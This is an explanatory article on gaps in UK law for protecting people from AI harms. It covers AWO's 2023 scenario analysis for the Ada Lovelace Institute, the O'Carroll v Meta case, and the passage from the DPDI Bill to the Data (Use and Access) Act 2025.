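# Alex Lawrence-Archer on gaps in UK law for protecting people from AI harms

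## Who Alex Lawrence-Archer is and how AWO tested the law

Alex Lawrence-Archer is a British solicitor who specialises in data protection, privacy and the law on new technologies. He works at AWO, a law firm and consultancy on data rights, the legal rights people have over information about themselves. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, asked AWO to work out whether UK law would protect people harmed by AI systems. AWO concluded in *Effective protection against AI harms* (2023) that the law often would not. Lawrence-Archer commented publicly on that work. The same year he told a House of Commons committee that a bill before Parliament would weaken the protection people already had.

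He came to the subject partly through working in business. The Social Market Foundation's *Alex Lawrence-Archer*, a profile on the think tank's website, lists an early spell as a litigator at the law firm Linklaters and four years in international development in Kenya, Brussels and New York. He then became chief operating officer of Brolly, a London insurance start-up, in the year before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and had to make a business built on customers' data comply with it. He next held the same job at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that worked on AI ethics, where he set up a team to study public attitudes to AI. According to the legal directory Chambers, he is best known at AWO for acting for claimants, but he also advises controllers, the organisations that decide why and how personal data is used, including a major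 internet browser provider with new advertising products.

AWO grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy got hold of data on millions of Facebook users. Luminate, which funded the firm, recalls in *Introducing a new data rights agency* that it paid a consultant to develop the business model and then gave AWO a grant, aiming to create a firm whose core mission was protecting people's rights. Luminate also helped the Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018. The institute calls AWO's analysis independent, and the legal reasoning can be judged on its merits, but client and firm started from similar sympathies.

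### What it took to enforce one data right

Lawrence-Archer was one of the AWO solicitors who acted for Tanya O'Carroll, a human rights campaigner, against Facebook's parent company, Meta. In 2017, Facebook was showing O'Carroll advertisements about babies and motherhood before she had told family and friends she was pregnant. Computer Weekly's *Meta settles lawsuit over surveillance business model* reports that she sued in November 2022, relying on Article 21 of the UK GDPR, the UK's general data protection law. Article 21 lets people object to the use of their data for direct marketing. This right is absolute, so the organisation using the data must stop when someone objects, whatever its own interests.

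The case then depended on the meaning of "direct marketing". Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2025) reported Meta's argument that its advertisements target groups of at least 100 users, not individuals. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, joined the case to help the court with this point and sided with O'Carroll. The ICO's *O’Carroll v Meta* summarises its argument that the UK GDPR covers online advertising, that direct marketing means advertising directed to particular individuals, and that Meta was doing this to O'Carroll. The ICO added that its submissions were not a formal finding that Meta had broken the law.

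Meta settled in March 2025, days before the hearing. It agreed to stop using O'Carroll's data to target advertisements at her, which was more or less everything she had asked for. The case had taken well over two years, and the settlement applied only to her.

The case settled, so it set no legal precedent, as Ravi Naik, AWO's legal director, told the Law Gazette. Inforrm nevertheless described the outcome as a precedent for others. Meta still maintains that its advertising falls outside the right to object. Naik and Lawrence-Archer both put more weight on the ICO's intervention, which Lawrence-Archer called rare. Anyone whom Meta refuses can now complain to the regulator free of charge, and the ICO's *Statement on O'Carroll vs Meta* (2025) invites people to do so. Naik thought it reasonable to assume that the ICO would uphold such a complaint, but that prediction is less reliable than a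 judgment would be.

O'Carroll had advantages that few people share. She had run Amnesty International's technology programme, she knew the right existed, and she had specialist lawyers. Naik said the low point of his career was having to warn people with otherwise very good cases that legal costs could ruin them. In English civil courts the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal bill, so suing a rich opponent is financially risky even with a strong claim.

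### A plan that leaned on existing law

On 29 March 2023, the UK government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, that made how well people can enforce their existing rights a central question for AI policy. The EU was then drafting a dedicated AI Act, but British ministers proposed no AI statute or regulator. They set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable. Organisations should be suitably open about how they use AI and able to explain what it does. They should use it fairly, and someone should be accountable for it. People should be able to challenge a harmful outcome and have it put right.

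The principles had no legal force. Regulators would not even have to take them into account, although the government said it might introduce such a duty later. "Central functions" inside government would monitor risks and support the regulators.

The plan could work only as well as the laws and regulators it relied on. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which commissioned AWO for its report *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), pointed out there that large parts of the economy have no regulator with overall responsibility for them, including recruitment and employment, much of education and policing, benefits and tax administration by central government, and retail. People harmed by AI in those areas have to rely on laws that apply across all sectors. Little had changed by the end of 2025, when Smakman wrote in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (2025) that the UK still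 had no legislation aimed specifically at AI and no timetable for any.

The UK GDPR matters most, because so many AI systems run on personal data. It requires controllers to have a lawful reason for using such data, to tell people how they use it, and to assess the dangers before any high-risk use. People can ask for copies of their data and can object to some uses. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that this body of law has no concept of artificial intelligence. It grew out of worries in the early 1990s about digital records. Its rules on automated decisions come closest to covering AI. In 2023, Article 22 barred organisations, with a few exceptions, from making solely automated decisions (those without meaningful human involvement) that had legal or similarly significant effects on a person.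 Parliament revised that article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

The ICO enforces the UK GDPR across the whole economy, from corner shops to government departments. People can also bring their own claims in the civil courts, as O'Carroll did.

The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination linked to protected characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it. Indirect discrimination is the more likely problem with software, since a system can disadvantage a group without using the characteristic at all. The Act applies to decisions made with AI at work as it does to those made by a human manager. Campbell's *Using AI to make or influence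 workplace decisions* lists shift scheduling, performance scores and dismissal among the uses that employers have to check against existing law. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Act, and workers can take their own claims to an Employment Tribunal.

The Employment Rights Act 1996 is narrower. It gives employees basic entitlements, including a proper statement of pay and protection against unfair dismissal. No regulator polices these entitlements as the ICO polices data protection. Employees enforce them individually in the Employment Tribunal, and many gig workers do not count as employees.

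In finance, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates a single industry, writes detailed rules for it and has strong powers to punish firms. Customers can take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves them for free and without the need for a lawyer. These protections add to those a bank's customer has under the UK GDPR and the Equality Act.

### Five questions for three invented cases

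The institute gave AWO three scenarios in which an AI system does unintended harm. In one, an employer uses AI to manage shifts. In another, a lender uses it to analyse biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour, as part of a mortgage application. In the third, the Department for Work and Pensions runs a chatbot that advises people applying for benefits. AWO then put the same five questions to each:

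1. Does the law require the organisation to consider anything before it uses the tool?
2. Is a regulator likely to prevent the harm by enforcing those requirements?
3. Could the person affected find out about the harm and prove it?
4. Does that person have a legal right to redress, such as compensation or a changed decision?
5. Is it practical for an ordinary person to use that right?

AWO considers protection effective only if it passes on all five questions. This standard is deliberately more demanding than asking whether a relevant law exists. The first two questions are about preventing harm, and the other three are about what a person can do after it has happened. Failing any one of those three is usually enough to defeat the person's claim.

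Sometimes no legal duty exists. The Equality Act, for example, doesn't help when an AI system treats everybody equally badly, because that isn't discrimination. Where a duty does exist, AWO thought it unrealistic to expect the ICO and the EHRC to enforce it across the whole economy, because it believed neither had enough powers, money or information. AWO also said the regulators "have not always made full use of the powers they have."

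It is easy to overlook that people must first discover how their data has been used. O'Carroll could see the advertisements on her own screen, but someone refused a loan sees only the refusal. Lawrence-Archer discussed this problem when he gave evidence to MPs on 10 May 2023, recorded in Hansard (2023). People cannot find out what an organisation has done with their data, or correct it, until they have copies of that data. The ICO generally expects them to complain to the controller first. Some controllers hand the data over quickly and others argue, and he told the committee that resolving even a basic breach could take as long as 10 to 12 months.

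A person who gets that far may find that the rule gives them no claim. For example, "contestability and redress" is one of the white paper's principles, but nobody can sue over it because it has no legal force. Even a sound claim may be out of reach if it can only be pursued through the courts. A person can complain to an ombudsman for free if a bank breaches the UK GDPR, but may need to bring a costly civil claim if an employer commits the same breach.

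Lawrence-Archer, a solicitor at AWO, put the idea more briefly when the institute published its report in July 2023. In Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, he said that protecting ordinary people takes regulation, strong regulators, rights to redress and realistic ways of enforcing those rights. The institute credits the 2023 analysis to AWO and names no individual lawyers, so the ratings are the firm's and cannot safely be attributed to him. For a follow-up study in 2025, AWO named Lawrence-Archer and a colleague, Lucie Audibert, as having done the legal work.

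### The assumption behind the results

The institute asked AWO to take the law as it stood in 2023 and suppose that the government had carried out the white paper and that Parliament had passed the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill) exactly as drafted. The bill would have loosened the UK GDPR, including its limits on automated decisions. It never became law, so the legal system AWO assessed never existed.

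The institute states this assumption when it introduces the scenarios, but elsewhere in the same report it cites AWO's work as showing that people lack protection "under existing legislation". The slip probably does little harm to much of the analysis, because the ICO's budget, the cost of going to court and the limits of the Employment Rights Act would have been the same with or without the bill. Ratings that depend on what a controller must do before it uses a tool, or on the rules for automated decisions, need more caution, because there the law in force in 2023 was stricter than the version AWO had to assume. The other half of the assumption, that regulators would apply principles they were free to ignore, favours the government.

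Invented cases suit this kind of work because there are few real ones. Laura Irvine, a lawyer who gave evidence to the same committee as Lawrence-Archer, told MPs that court and tribunal decisions on data protection were "pretty sparse". Claims that settle, like O'Carroll's, don't add to them. With a scenario, lawyers can fix the facts and follow one person's problem from the design of the tool to the point of going to court, before anyone gets hurt. Asking the same questions about a workplace, a lender and a government department also lets them see how much depends on where the harm happens.

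The three scenarios are evidence of where protection could break down, but they cannot show how often such harms occur or what share of the people harmed get a remedy. The institute picked the cases, and others might have come out better or worse. AWO's ratings, such as "medium", "poor" and "unlikely", are lawyers' judgements about what regulators and courts would probably do, and another firm could reasonably have rated some differently.

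## Three cases from 2023: work shifts, a mortgage and a benefits chatbot

None of the people in AWO's three invented cases had effective protection, because each case failed at least one of the five questions. The mortgage applicant came closest, since finance has its own regulator and a free ombudsman. The worker whose shifts an AI system managed had some legal rights but no practical way to use them. The person seeking advice from a chatbot run by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had the least protection in advance and an easier complaint route afterwards. The Ada Lovelace Institute published AWO's ratings in July 2023:

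| Question | Work shifts | Biometric mortgage check | DWP benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there legal duties before use? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Is a regulator likely to prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove it? | Low/medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to use that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

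### Worse shifts, but no dismissal

AWO found that the UK GDPR and the Equality Act put some requirements on the employer before it used the scheduling tool. Those requirements did not address every harm in the scenario or stop the employer from using the tool.

Suppose a warehouse introduces software that ranks staff by their past availability and speed. One worker loses her better-paid weekend shifts and gets short ones at awkward hours. She keeps her job, and her employer pays her correctly for the hours she works. She has no evidence that the software treats women, older people or any other protected group worse.

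Most of her possible claims under the Employment Rights Act fail because she has not been dismissed, so she cannot claim unfair dismissal. She could resign and argue that her employer's conduct amounted to dismissal, but she would have to give up her income first and then prove a serious breach of contract. That is hard if the contract lets the employer change her shifts. The pay statement she is entitled to helps a little as evidence, because it shows that her earnings fell, but it doesn't show how the software ranked her.

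The Equality Act claim depends on a link to a protected characteristic, and there could plausibly be one. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *Exploring workplace discrimination in the age of AI* discusses shift allocation under indirect discrimination, because a tool that analyses past availability and productivity can give some staff fewer shifts. The warehouse worker might have a case if her availability was low because of a disability or childcare, but probably not if she is simply slower than her colleagues.

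That leaves a civil claim under the UK GDPR. She would have to identify something unlawful in how her employer used her data, because bad shifts alone do not breach data protection law. Perhaps the records of her working speed were wrong, or nobody told her about the software. She would then have to show that the breach caused her financial loss or distress, which means working out what shifts she would have had without it. Her employer holds most of the evidence. She can ask for a copy of her own data but not her colleagues', which she may need to make sense of the ranking.

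She would also have to bring this claim in the civil courts, separately from any Employment Tribunal claim. If the court treated it as a small claim, she would face less risk of paying her employer's legal costs. But she would then have to argue a technical case herself, or pay a lawyer whose fees she mostly could not recover, to claim the value of some lost weekend shifts. AWO rated redress in this scenario "impractical".

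Even people with strong discrimination claims may be unable to afford court. An Uber Eats driver could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, described his case on 4 February 2026 in evidence for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. She said the software was worse at recognising black faces, and that the driver could not have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's support. According to Hill Dickinson, he received a financial settlement in 2024. He knew something had gone wrong because the app locked him out, and he could connect it to his race. The warehouse worker has neither advantage, and the EHRC would have no discrimination case to fund.

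### A free ombudsman for the mortgage applicant

The lender in AWO's second scenario was more heavily regulated, because it had to follow the FCA's rules as well as the UK GDPR and the Equality Act. AWO therefore thought the lender might not be allowed to use the biometric tool as the scenario described.

Consumer protection comes into the mortgage case only through financial rules, and AWO's ratings rest on those rather than on general consumer law, which covers businesses across the economy. The FCA's rules bind the lender because it is a regulated financial firm dealing with a customer. Since 31 July 2023 they have included the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If a recruiter used the same tool on job applicants, the FCA's rules would not apply and the applicants could not go to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

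AWO rated the chance of a regulator preventing the harm as "medium", the highest of the three cases, because the FCA has a narrow focus and strong powers. Approved consumer bodies can also send the FCA a "super-complaint" about a practice that is harming consumers across a market, so the FCA doesn't have to rely only on individual customers working out what happened to them.

The applicant's own route is simple by comparison with the warehouse worker's. She complains to the lender, which normally has eight weeks to reply, and if she is unhappy with the answer she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so she doesn't have to present a legal argument. If she accepts the decision, the lender has to comply with it. (The institute's table says the service works "with need for legal representation", almost certainly a misprint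 for "without".)

However, the applicant has to suspect something first. AWO considered the harm especially hard for her to identify because the tool's logic was so opaque, even with her right to information under the UK GDPR. Hill Dickinson warns that video interview software that assesses faces and tone of voice may disadvantage neurodiverse people or people with speech impairments. A lender's tool could do the same. An applicant with a stammer might know that the lender had recorded her voice without knowing that the recording had counted against her. To show a pattern, she would need to know how the tool scored other people, and her own file wouldn't include those scores.

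The ombudsman can ask the lender for information, but only after someone has complained. The FCA can examine a lender's treatment of all its customers without waiting for this applicant to notice anything. For a harm this hard to notice, that power may be more useful than the free complaint service.

### Bad advice from a benefits chatbot

AWO thought the UK GDPR probably did not rule out the DWP's chatbot. The government had published further guidance for public bodies on using AI, but it was not binding and nobody monitored whether they followed it.

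Ministers still had no clear answer to this in 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave evidence on 25 February for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said the DWP had to comply with regulation and with the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects equality. He added that the Government Digital Service sets common standards, but each department is responsible for its own ethics. When an MP asked what powers the service had to enforce its standards, Narayan said this was outside his portfolio and offered to write to her.

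Enforcement looked even weaker. AWO rated it "very unlikely" that a regulator would prevent the harm, because that depended entirely on the ICO, which takes a light-touch approach to public bodies. AWO added that this approach arguably gives those bodies less reason to comply.

If the chatbot wrongly tells a man he doesn't qualify for a benefit, he may never apply. The answer looks much like a correct one, and the UK GDPR does not require the DWP to explain an automated decision on the spot. He may learn the truth months later from an advice charity. People can appeal against the DWP's benefit decisions, but it hasn't made one about him. He is left to complain of maladministration, meaning that the department did its job badly, under a compensation scheme that the DWP runs voluntarily. If that fails, he can take the complaint to the Parliamentary Ombudsman.

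He doesn't need a lawyer for any of this, so AWO rated his route "practical", like the mortgage applicant's. The rating mainly describes how easily a person can complain, and the two have quite different prospects of compensation. The DWP scheme may not cover all the losses that follow from the mistake, such as the cost of losing his home after he fell behind on the rent. The Parliamentary Ombudsman can recommend compensation but can't force the department to pay it, whereas a lender has to obey a Financial Ombudsman decision that the customer accepts.

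Real errors in benefits administration suggest that AWO was right to worry about this area. Stephenson told the Joint Committee that social security was less well regulated than fields such as healthcare. She gave the example of HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, which had tried to stop child benefit claims by people who had left the country. She said that in 63% of those cases, the people had not left permanently. Some had come home over the land border between the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland, and others had never taken their flight.

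Those mistakes came from poor travel data. They show that a public body can act on bad automated evidence against many families before anyone corrects it. But they involved a different department and a system for catching false claims, so they aren't evidence of how a DWP advice chatbot would perform.

### What the ICO and EHRC can do

In the workplace and benefits cases, protection before harm occurs depends mainly on regulators that cover the whole economy. AWO doubted that the ICO and the EHRC had enough powers, money and information, or that they would readily use the powers they had. Later evidence supports some of these doubts better than others.

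William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, told the Joint Committee that the ICO had the powers it needed to step in when things went wrong. Stephenson said the EHRC's problem was less a lack of powers, particularly under the Equality Act, than a lack of capacity. But neither body can refuse permission for a new AI product. Organisations have to consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data, although Malcolm confirmed that it has no veto. So the regulators may well have enough power to investigate a harmful system and still be badly placed to prevent the harm, which is what AWO asked about.

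The ICO's ability to get information is improving. Malcolm said the Data (Use and Access) Act would let it compel witnesses and demand technical reports from outside experts at the company's expense. These powers should make it easier to examine an opaque scheduling or lending tool once the ICO knows which one to investigate.

Knowing where to look is hard because organisations don't always understand their own systems. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI* reports its main finding, that many employers using such tools were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it or knowing what safeguards they should have. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is, and hiring is different from shift management. But if an employer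 doesn't know that software is making the decision, a rejected applicant has little chance of finding out.

AWO's criticism holds up best on funding, at least for the EHRC. The EHRC's budget was £17.1 million in 2012, which was then the minimum it needed to do its legal duties, and Stephenson said it had stayed there since. She expected a small increase in the coming financial year. She said the freeze amounted to a 35% cut over ten years, during which the EHRC also took on new work such as gender pay gap reporting. The government had promised to talk to regulators about their future needs before its spending review, but Stephenson said it never did so with the EHRC. Social security was one of the areas where she wanted to do more.

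AWO's complaint about unused powers fits the ICO's record shortly before the 2023 analysis. In *Digital Privacy*, the campaign group Open Rights Group counted no enforcement notices and only four UK GDPR fines in 2021–22, totalling £183,000. All four concerned data security, so none punished an organisation for making unfair decisions about people. Fines are an incomplete measure, because the ICO also works with developers early on. Malcolm regards this as one of the most effective things it does, and nobody can count the harms it prevents. Even so, a company planning a dubious scheduling tool in 2022 had little reason to fear a penalty.

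The EHRC's work on AI also tends towards advice. In *AI and equality law*, a set of slides from March 2025, EHRC solicitor Ali-Adib (2025) gave as examples a ten-step guide for public bodies, six case studies for councils and joint guidance with the ICO and a Dutch human rights body. This helps councils that want to comply. The EHRC also backs litigation, as it did in the Uber Eats case, but with a frozen budget it can't do that for everyone with a good claim.

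The Joint Committee on Human Rights was not persuaded by the ICO's assurances. Its final report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists the lack of effective remedy and the limits of regulatory action among the problems with existing protections. The committee's announcement, UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed* (2026), calls the existing framework ill-equipped to prevent or respond to a range of risks.

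### Would it be enough to enforce existing law?

Some lawyers think the rules are largely adequate and that the problem is putting them into practice. Two legal academics, Abrusci and Mackenzie-Gray Scott, made this case in October 2023 in *AI: we may not need a new human right*. They argued that data protection, discrimination and human rights law already protect people from the harmful effects of automated decisions. New laws take time and money to negotiate, and courts and lawyers can take decades to settle what they mean. In a companion article for Verfassungsblog (2023), they added that the technology might have changed by the time a new law was working, and that new rules might only duplicate existing ones.

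Abrusci and Mackenzie-Gray Scott were arguing against a proposed human right not to be subject to automated decisions. They were not responding to AWO, but their views on enforcement are close to AWO's. They warned that existing laws can become ineffective if nobody enforces them, and they wanted compulsory impact assessments, human supervision, complaints processes and a competent, properly funded oversight body. The DWP claimant and the warehouse worker had no such body in 2023. Lawrence-Archer told Computer Weekly that "significant gaps" meant AI harms might not be sufficiently prevented or addressed. Weak enforcement can create such a gap as easily as a missing right can.

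In 2026 the government was more confident in existing law. Narayan told the Joint Committee that organisations have the same legal responsibilities whether they use AI or an older statistical method, and that people could seek redress through the courts, the ICO and other existing routes. He accepted that some routes worked much better than others, and said he had not seen any single review of where the gaps on AI were.

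Enforcement alone would help the mortgage applicant most, since they already had a good right to redress and mainly needed someone to inspect the tool. It would help the benefits claimant less because, although the ICO could make the DWP comply with the UK GDPR, no regulator can enforce non-binding guidance or make a voluntary scheme pay for losses it doesn't cover.

The real disagreement is over the warehouse worker. If the law were perfectly enforced, her employer would have to tell her about the software, correct any errors in her data and avoid unlawful discrimination. It could still give her the same bad shifts based on accurate records. Human rights law would not fill the gap, because the Human Rights Act applies to public bodies and she works for a private company.

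A human manager could also give her bad shifts without breaking the law, so this may not be a gap in the law on AI specifically. But software makes the problem worse in one respect, because she could at least ask a manager for a reason and argue with the answer. Atkinson and Collins, in *Algorithmic Management*, think employment law should respond to that difference. They propose giving workers a right to contest any decision an algorithmic system makes about them, as well as trained representatives to deal with technology at work. That would let her challenge the shifts themselves, without first having to find a data breach or prove discrimination.

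## The data protection bill, the proposed reforms and what became law

While AWO was looking for gaps in the law, Parliament was considering the DPDI Bill, which Lawrence-Archer thought would widen some of them. He criticised it before a Commons committee in May 2023, and again in March 2024 in a briefing he wrote with Ravi Naik. The bill failed that spring. A new government then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which dropped some of the changes he had objected to and kept others.

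### The case for the bill

In its 2021 consultation, quoted in ITPro's *UK gov urged to protect human right to review AI decisions*, the government said the operation of Article 22, the rule on automated decisions, was "subject to uncertainty" and raised the possibility of removing it. BCS, the professional body for IT, wanted to keep the article while AI was still at an early stage, although one of its lawyers agreed that people's rights needed to be clearer. The bill that followed rewrote Article 22. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the wider aim was to reduce the burden of data protection law on businesses.

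Medical researchers gave MPs some of the best arguments for the bill. Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023) records the evidence of Tom Schumacher from Medtronic, a medical device maker. One of its businesses uses videos of operations to develop technology for surgeons, and hospitals often agreed to this only after long discussions about what the research involved. Schumacher expected the bill's definition of research to make agreement easier. He added that developers need data from real patients to remove bias from their products, so looser rules could also protect people from biased AI.

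Lawrence-Archer acknowledged to MPs that the GDPR imposes costs on businesses of all sizes. But he doubted that the bill would save many of them much, because firms trading with Europe would still have to follow the EU's rules. He thought the largest companies would gain most, since they could afford to treat British and European users differently. He also said that AWO had helped Reset, which campaigns on technology policy, with its written evidence on the bill.

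### Four objections

The bill would have changed the definition of personal data to cover only information from which somebody was likely to be able to identify a person. This would have mattered most for pseudonymised data, where codes replace names. For example, a gambling company might keep coded records of its customers' bets, and a hacker could match the codes to names. Lawrence-Archer said the bill would leave such records unprotected if a hack was possible but unlikely.

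Jonathan Sellors of UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 people, told the same committee that the bill's approach was reasonable. He said that identifying someone from genetic data alone would usually take an enormous effort, but conceded that his postcode, age and gender would identify him quite easily. Schumacher saw no new danger as long as the GDPR's other safeguards remained. This doesn't answer Lawrence-Archer's objection, because those safeguards apply only to data that meets the definition of personal data.

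He was also worried about "recognised legitimate interests". Under the existing law, an organisation can use data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, but it must balance that interest against those of the people affected. The bill listed purposes, including preventing crime, that would not require this balancing. Lawrence-Archer gave the example of a home CCTV camera that films the neighbours' gardens and front windows. In recent cases, an important argument against such cameras was that the neighbours' interests outweighed the owner's interest in detecting crime. Under the bill, the owner could ignore the neighbours' interests.

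He acknowledged that the owner would still have to show that the filming was necessary for preventing crime. In *The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, a briefing for the Social Market Foundation, Lawrence-Archer and Naik (2024) gave examples with more at stake. Gig economy platforms could more easily justify tracking workers by citing fraud, and shops could more easily scan thousands of customers a day with facial recognition to reduce petty theft.

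A third change would have made it easier to refuse people copies of their own data. The UK GDPR lets a controller refuse only requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The bill replaced this with "vexatious or excessive" and required controllers to consider factors such as their relationship with the person asking. Lawrence-Archer and Naik could not tell whether a request would count as more or less vexatious if it came from an employee. They feared that controllers would start asking people why they wanted their data, which the existing law doesn't allow. MPs had heard that these requests were a burden on small companies, so ministers had a reason to act, but the new test also applied to large companies that had good lawyers and information they wanted to keep hidden.

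The last objection was that the bill would delay complaints. Lawrence-Archer told MPs in 2023 that it would effectively double a process that could already take 10 to 12 months, because people would have to win an argument about access before they could find out what had gone wrong and complain about it. A year later, he and Naik also took account of the bill's longer deadlines and predicted that many standard complaints would take 20 months or longer. Both lawyers act for claimants, and their forecast depends on controllers refusing more requests. A person whose employer handed over the data promptly would not have faced the extra stage.

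### Why access comes before a challenge

People often need their data to challenge an AI decision, so refusing their access request can prevent the challenge. Alexandra Sinclair of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told the committee that Uber and Ola drivers had used access requests to find out that the companies had treated them unfairly. Lawrence-Archer and Naik add that in 2023 a group of British gig workers used their GDPR rights to win judgments reversing their "robo-firing", or dismissal by software.

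A delivery app might close a courier's account because its software suspects fraud. She thinks the software misread her location, but she needs the location records to prove it. If the company calls her request for them vexatious, she has to complain to the company, then to the ICO, and perhaps go to court before she can contest the closure. By then she has probably found other work and missed the deadline for any employment claim (usually three months in 2024), so the company could win without having to defend what its software did.

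### Article 22 and the change of default

The old Article 22 generally barred solely automated decisions with serious effects on people, such as a refusal of credit. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces its three exceptions, which allowed such a decision if it was necessary for a contract with the person, if domestic law authorised it and provided safeguards, or if the person had explicitly consented.

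The bill reversed this presumption, as the Law Gazette explained. Organisations could make most solely automated decisions if they had safeguards, such as a way for people to contest the result. The Ada Lovelace Institute called this "in practice, a lower level of protection". Lord Clement-Jones argued in his foreword to the 2024 briefing that the bill moved responsibility for ensuring that a decision was lawful from the organisation to the person affected.

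Lawrence-Archer did not make these arguments. He didn't mention Article 22 in his evidence, and he and Naik did not discuss the change in their part of the briefing. Two other witnesses, Sinclair and Laura Irvine of the Law Society of Scotland, attacked it on the afternoon he appeared. Sinclair pointed to Australia's Robodebt scandal, in which an automated system made more than 500,000 incorrect decisions about people on benefits. Irvine said the bill would make automated decisions close to the default, with safeguards as an add-on.

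The old article prohibited less than the word "prohibition" suggests. A lender could often rely on the contract exception, and the Ada Lovelace Institute itself doubted that the existing safeguards protected people applying for loans. But a default prohibition still matters when harm is hard to notice, because the organisation must find an exception before it uses the software. A right to contest helps only people who already know about the decision and suspect that it is wrong.

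### What the critics wanted instead

Three of the four recommendations from Lawrence-Archer and Naik concerned the bill. They wanted Parliament to remove recognised legitimate interests and the lower thresholds for refusing requests, and to clarify the new definition of personal data. The fourth would have added to existing law by letting representative bodies bring claims and "super-complaints" on behalf of data subjects. A charity could already act for people who asked it to, but it could not bring a data protection claim for a whole group without their instructions. The new power would have let a union sue over a scheduling tool without waiting for a worker to risk her own money, although the union would still have had to show that the employer had broken the law.

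The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed broader reforms in July 2023. It told the government to rethink the bill, review the protections in the UK GDPR and the Equality Act, and create new rights where that review found gaps. It also wanted a single statement of the rights people have when they deal with AI. It suggested piloting an AI ombudsman for people with no existing complaints service. The ombudsman would take up their complaints as citizens, consumers or workers and tell regulators what it learned from them. The institute noted that the government was planning an advice service for businesses confused by the rules on AI but nothing similar for the public.

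An ombudsman would spare the warehouse worker in AWO's first scenario the cost of court but wouldn't necessarily help her win, because an ombudsman applying existing law would have the same trouble finding a breach. The proposed review matters more in her case because it could lead to a new right.

AWO's 2023 analysis stressed a different gap. It found that people "lack legally mandated, meaningful, and in-context transparency" that would alert them to possible harm and let them prove it, according to written evidence published by UK Parliament. The institute proposed giving people more meaningful information about the logic behind individual decisions, including partly automated ones. This would help the mortgage applicant, who can complain to an ombudsman for free but doesn't know that her voice counted against her.

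Ministers did not take the institute's advice on the bill. They added 150 pages of amendments at a late stage in the Commons and sent the bill to the House of Lords. In their February 2024 response to the AI white paper consultation, they left the five principles without legal force for the time being and offered regulators £10 million to develop AI expertise. This partly answered the institute, which had asked for more money for regulators, but it gave people no new way to get redress.

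### From the failed bill to the 2025 Act

The DPDI Bill was still in the Lords when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called a general election in May 2024, and it fell when Parliament closed. The new Labour government introduced its own bill that October. According to the government's guidance, *Data Use and Access Act 2025* (2025), it became law on 19 June 2025. On the disputed points the two compare as follows:

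| Disputed point | DPDI Bill | Data (Use and Access) Act |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrower, covering only data from which identification is likely | No change to the old definition |
| Recognised legitimate interests | Included, with no balancing test | Included, with no balancing test |
| Refusing people's requests | Allowed if "vexatious or excessive" | Old test kept: "manifestly unfounded or excessive" |
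| Searching for people's data | Less thorough search required | Search need only be reasonable and proportionate |
| Time to answer requests | Longer | Controllers can pause the clock in some cases |
| Solely automated decisions | Mostly allowed, with safeguards | Mostly allowed, with safeguards |

Lawrence-Archer and Naik therefore got what they wanted on the definition of personal data and the test for refusing requests. The courier whose account an app closed can still ask for her data without having to show that she isn't being vexatious. The Act also kept the duty to assess the dangers before any high-risk use of data, which the institute had said the DPDI Bill would weaken.

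The limit on searches remained in the final Act. It applied as soon as the Act became law and was backdated to 1 January 2024, according to Mondaq's *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025). Courts had already read a similar limit into the old law, so this probably changes less than the vexatious test would have. Critics quoted in The European's *The legal case against Britain’s new data regime* fear that public authorities will use the limit to narrow legitimate requests, which would make mistakes harder to detect in areas such as welfare.

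The Act keeps recognised legitimate interests too. Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) lists preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people among the purposes, so the CCTV objection still stands. Parliament left out "democratic engagement", which Lawrence-Archer and Naik had expected political candidates to use to target voters. The Act also keeps a wide definition of research. Lawrence-Archer had told MPs that this would suit platforms such as Google that already hold a lot of data. The explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025) confirm that commercial research can qualify if it can reasonably be called scientific.

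### The new Articles 22A to 22D

The government followed the DPDI Bill closely on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles.

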